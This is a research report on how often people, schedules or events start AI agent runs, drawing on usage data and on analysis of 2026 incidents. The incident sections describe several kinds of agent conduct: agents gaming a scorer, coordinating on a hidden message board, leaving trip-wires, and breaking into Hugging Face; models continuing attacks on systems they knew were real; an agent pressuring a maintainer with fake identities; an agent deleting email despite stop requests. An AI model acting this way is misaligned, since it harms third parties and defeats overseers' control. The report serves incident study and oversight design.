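| Unattended time | Time the system works with nobody watching | At least 32 minutes, between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. |
| Time since the last human act | How long before a given moment in a run its originator acted | Minutes for the prompts, months for the wake-ups |

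The share of runs started by a person could be 100% even if one request led to three days of unattended work, so describing how closely people are involved takes several measures.

### What Anthropic measured in February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026. The data came from interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns, and from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API, which outside software uses to call the company's models.

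A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Turn length only roughly measures how long Claude Code runs unattended, because a faster model shortens turns even if nobody watches more closely, and some users may watch all of a long turn.

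Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users no longer checking every action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong.

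That explanation fits both trends, but the figures also compare different people. The approval data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones. Claude made these judgments from the context of each call. When Anthropic checked some by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

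None of these figures measures how often people start runs. The Claude Code data come from sessions in which a person is present and prompting, so they leave out runs that would lower the human share. The API data include agents that start on their own, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls into sessions, so it can't tell what started a run. Human involvement in a call doesn't show whether a person started the run either. A person may approve a payment in a run that a timer started, and nobody may be involved in the 200th call of a run that a person requested.

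In the API data, Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. System health checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Although the scores are rough and some of the calls may have been simulations, the scores suggest that a high share of unprompted runs doesn't necessarily mean high risk.

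### About ten actions for each prompt

Several studies of coding agents report similar amounts of work per prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Novices' prompts led to about five actions and experts' to about 12. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as "a substantial share of activity".

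Independent data show the same pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analyzed 45 long coding sessions, 42% of which spanned more than a day. *Codified Context* (2026) reports on 283 sessions from a single software project.

| Source | Human prompts | What the agents did | Per prompt |
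|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 229,000 | 2 million tool calls | About 9 |
| Khan and Kumar K S | 2,336 | 20,577 tool calls | About 9 |
| *Codified Context* | 2,801 | 16,522 agent turns | About 6 |

The figure for *Codified Context* isn't fully comparable, because one agent turn can contain several tool calls or none.

Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to or corrected the result after about 46% of prompts. The median turn took about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These results are close to Anthropic's, except on requests for clarification. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in this dataset, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic found that it asks more often than people interrupt. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not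 be typical users.

Long turns don't always involve much work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from the software company's customers, puts the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes, including idle time. One agent in its sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

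A person may also start a run but decide very little about it, for example by typing "continue". *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of coding conversations, identified six types of longer session. In one type, it classed 31% of the user's messages as "continuation", meaning that the user was mainly telling the model to carry on.

### Two answers from GitHub

Some GitHub records show what started each run. GitHub's cloud agent platform lets developers hand a task to an agent, usually GitHub's own Copilot, and receive the result as a pull request. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions from popular public projects, and almost all of them recorded a trigger.

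About 87% of sessions began with something a person normally does, such as typing a prompt, assigning an issue or mentioning the agent in a comment. Another 11% came through GitHub's API, its chat feature or connected products such as Slack, so either a person or a program could have started them. About 2% followed a failed automated job or an alert. Sessions averaged about 46 tool calls, roughly five times the average for a prompt in the interactive datasets.

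The pattern is nearly reversed in GitHub Agentic Workflows, another feature of the same site, which developers use to store an instruction together with its trigger. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 562,877 logs of such runs, saved over 90 days. Schedules started 44.9% of the runs, and people started 8.2% manually. The rest followed events such as a new pull request or comment. Some of these events were requests, since a developer can write a comment to call the agent. People therefore started between about 8% and 55% of the runs, depending on how many of the events were requests.

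The workflows produced about 6,250 logs a day, compared with about 840 cloud agent sessions a day in September. This comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different projects. It also leaves out the much larger number of conversations developers have with agents elsewhere. Richards and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis of 95.1 million turns of Copilot use.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a run. Of the 1.63 million log archives that Khelifi and colleagues downloaded, 1.07 million were empty. In an early check of 2,900 empty archives, 2,699 showed only skipped jobs, meaning a trigger had fired but the work hadn't gone ahead. Counting every trigger as a run would nearly triple the total. A few busy workflows can also distort the shares. The typical workflow had 16 logs, but three workflows that responded to automated checks produced about 4,000 each.

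An agent that wakes on a timer doesn't necessarily act on its own initiative. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents given heartbeats and scheduled jobs rarely used them to act independently. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The timers were unreliable at first, which may explain some of this, but after fixing them, the researchers saw independent activity only when the agents had explicit instructions.

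People can have a lot of control over work they didn't start. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that help maintain Microsoft's .NET software. One looks for test failures every 12 hours and files reports, another reads the reports and attempts repairs, and a third assesses their work each day and proposes changes to their instructions. Each agent starts on its own schedule, but people review the proposed changes before they take effect.

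The stored instructions in that study had a median length of about 557 words. Among files with at least 120 days of activity, 78% were still receiving updates in the fourth month. People may therefore have changed the instructions for a scheduled run after creating the schedule, although agents may have written some of the updates.

Studies also differ in what they mean by "started". *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) measures who started each pull request, not who started the run. It found that agents started at least 96% of pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started at least 95.6% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude. The Copilot figure is consistent with the finding that people start most Copilot sessions, because a developer who assigns an issue to Copilot starts the run, and Copilot then opens the pull request. Fewer than 0.1% of pull requests were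 both started and approved by agents.

Workflow files that call agents are still uncommon. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 197,000 active projects and found such files in 6,345, or about 3%. The share was 7.9% among projects less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. These files show what may start an agent, but not how often agents are started.

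### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. This count can't be used to tell how many of the agents were started by people. People could have made 30,000 separate requests, or 300 people could each have started a lead agent that then started about 100 others.

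Software checked every action the agents tried to take before it went ahead, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Each week, a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 cases to people. At that rate, people would have seen about 220 cases in a month when agents made more than a billion decisions. Staff may have looked at much more while supervising their own agents, but the published figures don't cover that.

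Anthropic also rated how far Claude had automated the company's research. It put 26% of the work at a level where Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It put none of the work it measured at the highest level, where a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it and deploy a solution without human involvement. These ratings come closer to measuring self-initiation than a count of agents does, but Anthropic was rating its own work.

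### What a log would need to record

GitHub's cloud agent records show that software can store the trigger of nearly every run. Many other logs don't. Jellyfish Research found no field in its Claude Code data that directly states how a session began. A useful record of one of the developer's heartbeat checks might look like this:

```
run:             November 12, 5:30 a.m.
trigger:         timer
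started by run:  none
instruction:     stored by the developer on March 3
last edit:       by the developer on October 20
last request:    November 11, 5:00 p.m.
approvals:       5 calls, all approved by software
result:          no alert sent
```

Recording the trigger alone doesn't show whether a person started a run. When a comment on GitHub starts one, the log also has to record whether a person, an agent or another program wrote the comment, and the line for edits should make the same distinction. If another run had started this one, including the earlier run's number would link the record to the rest of the chain.

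A log can record when a request for approval appeared and when the person answered, but it can't directly show whether they were paying attention. Someone who approved a long list of payments after half a second probably didn't read it.

Each run's record should include where its instruction came from, because older records may be deleted. GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days and the basic run records after 400 days, so a heartbeat that has been running for two years may have no record of its first run.

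Keeping complete transcripts for longer would also create a security risk. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of their 45 sessions. A short record of how each run began contains none of the conversation, so a company could keep it for years with much less risk.

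## Did the trigger matter in the AI incidents of 2026?

Investigators have reconstructed several incidents from 2026 in enough detail to show how the runs began and what people did before the harm. In the largest known cases, people had started the runs. If a system is safer because it runs only when someone starts it, the worst incidents should mostly have involved schedules, events and loops instead.

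### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task in a sealed environment, and to pass, it had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target program. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and they found those agents unreliable.

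Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared service for installing software and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early on July 11, they got Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on those servers.

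OpenAI's staff had a recent chance to reconsider these tests. According to OpenAI, an alert on June 27 led them to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity made the service unavailable, and OpenAI took the service offline the next day. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

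This resembles the time-outs with human review that Shavit and colleagues proposed. The review didn't prevent the attack, because the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warning signs.

More agents started on July 10 and 11, though METR doesn't specify whether a person or a script launched them. The last human act behind an agent's run therefore came anywhere from a few hours to four days before the breach. OpenAI had started the evaluation, but nobody had asked for the attack. During the runs, agents also took direction from one another. METR estimates that one coordinating agent, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back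 to that agent.

Many of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, ended around the start of July 12, and the attack slowed sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find that the intruder was probably its own agents until July 20, after an alert about other activity. It then blocked the test from running.

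### Other tests that reached real people

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

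In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but continued the attack. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's security software removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

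The earliest of these incidents took place in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations.

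In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the actions began. They ended every run within an hour of the alert.

### Two OpenClaw agents

Two incidents in February happened outside testing. In one, an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to a popular program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer declined it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's anonymous operator later wrote that they had told it to set up scheduled reminders to find projects and answer comments, and had not seen the post before it went online. If that account is accurate, scheduled runs led to harm that nobody requested.

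In the other incident, a user asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, it began deleting them instead and kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it. She said her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the conversation to make room, losing her instruction to wait.

### Seven incidents compared

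The table treats Anthropic's three incidents separately because they ended in different ways.

| Incident | What started the run | Last known human act before the harm | Time between | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's evaluation | Launching the agents | Hours to four days | Many runs ended; Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI later blocked the test |
| Break-in at a company with the same name as the target | An evaluation for Anthropic | Launching the test | Within each run | No stop by the model or by staff reported |
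| Malicious package | An evaluation for Anthropic | Launching the test | Within the run | The registry removed the package |
| Break-in after a wide search for targets | An evaluation for Anthropic | Launching the test | Within the run | The model stopped |
| Actions against real people | AISI's evaluation | Launching the tests | Within the runs | A maintainer refused the code; AISI ended the runs |
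| Attack on a maintainer | Scheduled reminders, by the operator's account | Setup and occasional short messages | Unclear | Nothing before publication |
| Deleted email | The user's request | Telling the agent to stop | Moments | The user ended it at the computer |

People started the runs in six of the seven incidents, and a schedule probably started the seventh. In the email case, a person was watching and objecting while the harm occurred. Having a person start a run is therefore not enough to make a system safe, though it may still offer some protection.

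A defender of human starts could object that OpenAI launched agents in huge batches for its evaluation, while the bookkeeper thinks about each request. At 40 starts a day, it would take 500 days to start 20,000 agents individually. The objection is fair, but it means that the protection comes from the limit on volume and the attention paid to each run. Knowing only that a person started the system wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

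### What changed the outcome when the start stayed the same

The tests also allow a comparison of runs that began in much the same way. In Anthropic's review, 6 of 141,006 runs led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because AISI counted less serious actions and Anthropic counted only break-ins. But they differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, so knowing that people launched a run as part of a test does little to help predict its outcome.

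The model mattered in AISI's exercise. Both of the unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so the other nine affected runs must have involved Mythos 5. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The numbers are small, and AISI warns against assuming that the same rates apply elsewhere.

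Whether the task was possible also made a large difference. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. These errors don't completely explain the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

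The scaffold and its instructions may matter even more. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during the same test. With the scaffold and system prompt from Codex, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test setup. But a large effect would be strong evidence that the trigger isn't the most important factor, because the runs started the same way in both setups.

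### Longer runs and wider access

The longer OpenAI's agents could work on a problem, the more likely they were to join the message board. In some tests, OpenAI allowed far more computation than its public products do, to measure the most its models could achieve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem outside testing. When staff used a model trained for long tasks, its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after it saw failures that earlier tests had missed.

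A cap on run length would probably have helped at Hugging Face. The attack weakened when many runs ended on July 12, although nobody is known to have ended them to stop the attack. METR says the attack may also have weakened because it had produced little the agents could use to trick the scorer.

Access to outside systems matters because an agent can't harm a company it has no way to reach. OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their internet access, Anthropic's testers left a connection open by mistake, and AISI provided one on purpose. AISI's agents weren't specifically told not to use the connection to deceive people. In a separate account of these runs, OpenAI also says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

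The OpenClaw agents didn't have to break into anything, because their owners had already given them the access they used. A rule requiring approval before publishing might have stopped the blog post. The email agent had been told to wait for approval, but that instruction was only text in a conversation. A check in the scaffold would have applied even if the model no longer had the instruction.

### When one run finds what another left behind

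OpenAI meant its agents to work separately, so that a human decision to launch them would create many small, independent runs. Instead, the agents became a group through the message board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. METR describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to report back about the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. An owner who checked only whether a run had ended could therefore miss activity that the run had left behind.

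Agents in separate runs can also help one another without exchanging messages. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain control of the software service. In AISI's exercise, an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left there by another company's agent.

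Resetting a model after each human request protects less if earlier runs have left things behind that the next run can find. OpenAI's models didn't need any memory of the earlier runs because the shared service had kept the work from those runs.

### How long it took to stop

AISI ended its runs less than an hour after the alert, but by then the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for three days. OpenAI stopped its evaluation more than a week after the first breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident about three months after it happened. As at Knight Capital, the harm depended heavily on how long the system ran before anyone stopped it.

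*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between early July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. They averaged about 163 an hour over 108 hours, including the preparation before the breach.

Both July incidents also spanned a weekend. The agents first breached Hugging Face on a Saturday and lost access on Monday, while AISI's agents acted from Saturday to Tuesday. The timing may be a coincidence, but runs that people start on a weekday can continue into the weekend, when fewer people are watching. Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

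OpenAI has also set itself a time limit. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring tools should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. At the average rate in Hugging Face's reconstruction, agents could take about 160 actions in that hour, compared with 17,600 over four and a half days.

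OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, an alert did reach staff in June, and they let the run continue. The new rule is stricter because it requires a pause when there is uncertainty. OpenAI is also working on software that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

### Incidents that nobody counted

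The high share of human-started incidents may partly reflect where investigators looked. Five of the seven incidents come from security tests, in which people launch many runs, often with safeguards switched off. Companies also keep the transcripts and sometimes search them. A person whose home assistant starts on a timer is unlikely to review thousands of its runs.

The number of uneventful runs matters too. Suppose that the six human-started incidents came from 12 million runs and the scheduled one came from 1 million. The rates would be

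6 / 12 million = 0.5 per million

1 / 1 million = 1 per million,

so scheduled runs would be twice as risky even though they caused only one of the seven incidents. If there had been 4 million scheduled runs instead, they would be half as risky as the human-started ones. Nobody has published the totals needed to choose between these possibilities.

Anthropic's review gives the total number of runs, 141,006, so readers can see how rare the six failures were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. If those logs also recorded what triggered every run, including the harmless ones, researchers could directly compare how often each type of trigger led to an incident.

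Even complete logs of runs would leave out the harm that people prevent by not starting a run, such as when a bookkeeper notices a false invoice and doesn't start the payment. To measure that benefit, a company could give the same tasks to two groups of agents in a safe test environment, with a person starting each run in one group and a timer starting each run in the other. Some tasks would need to contain a problem that an attentive person could notice, and the company would count both the runs that people chose not to start and the runs that went wrong.
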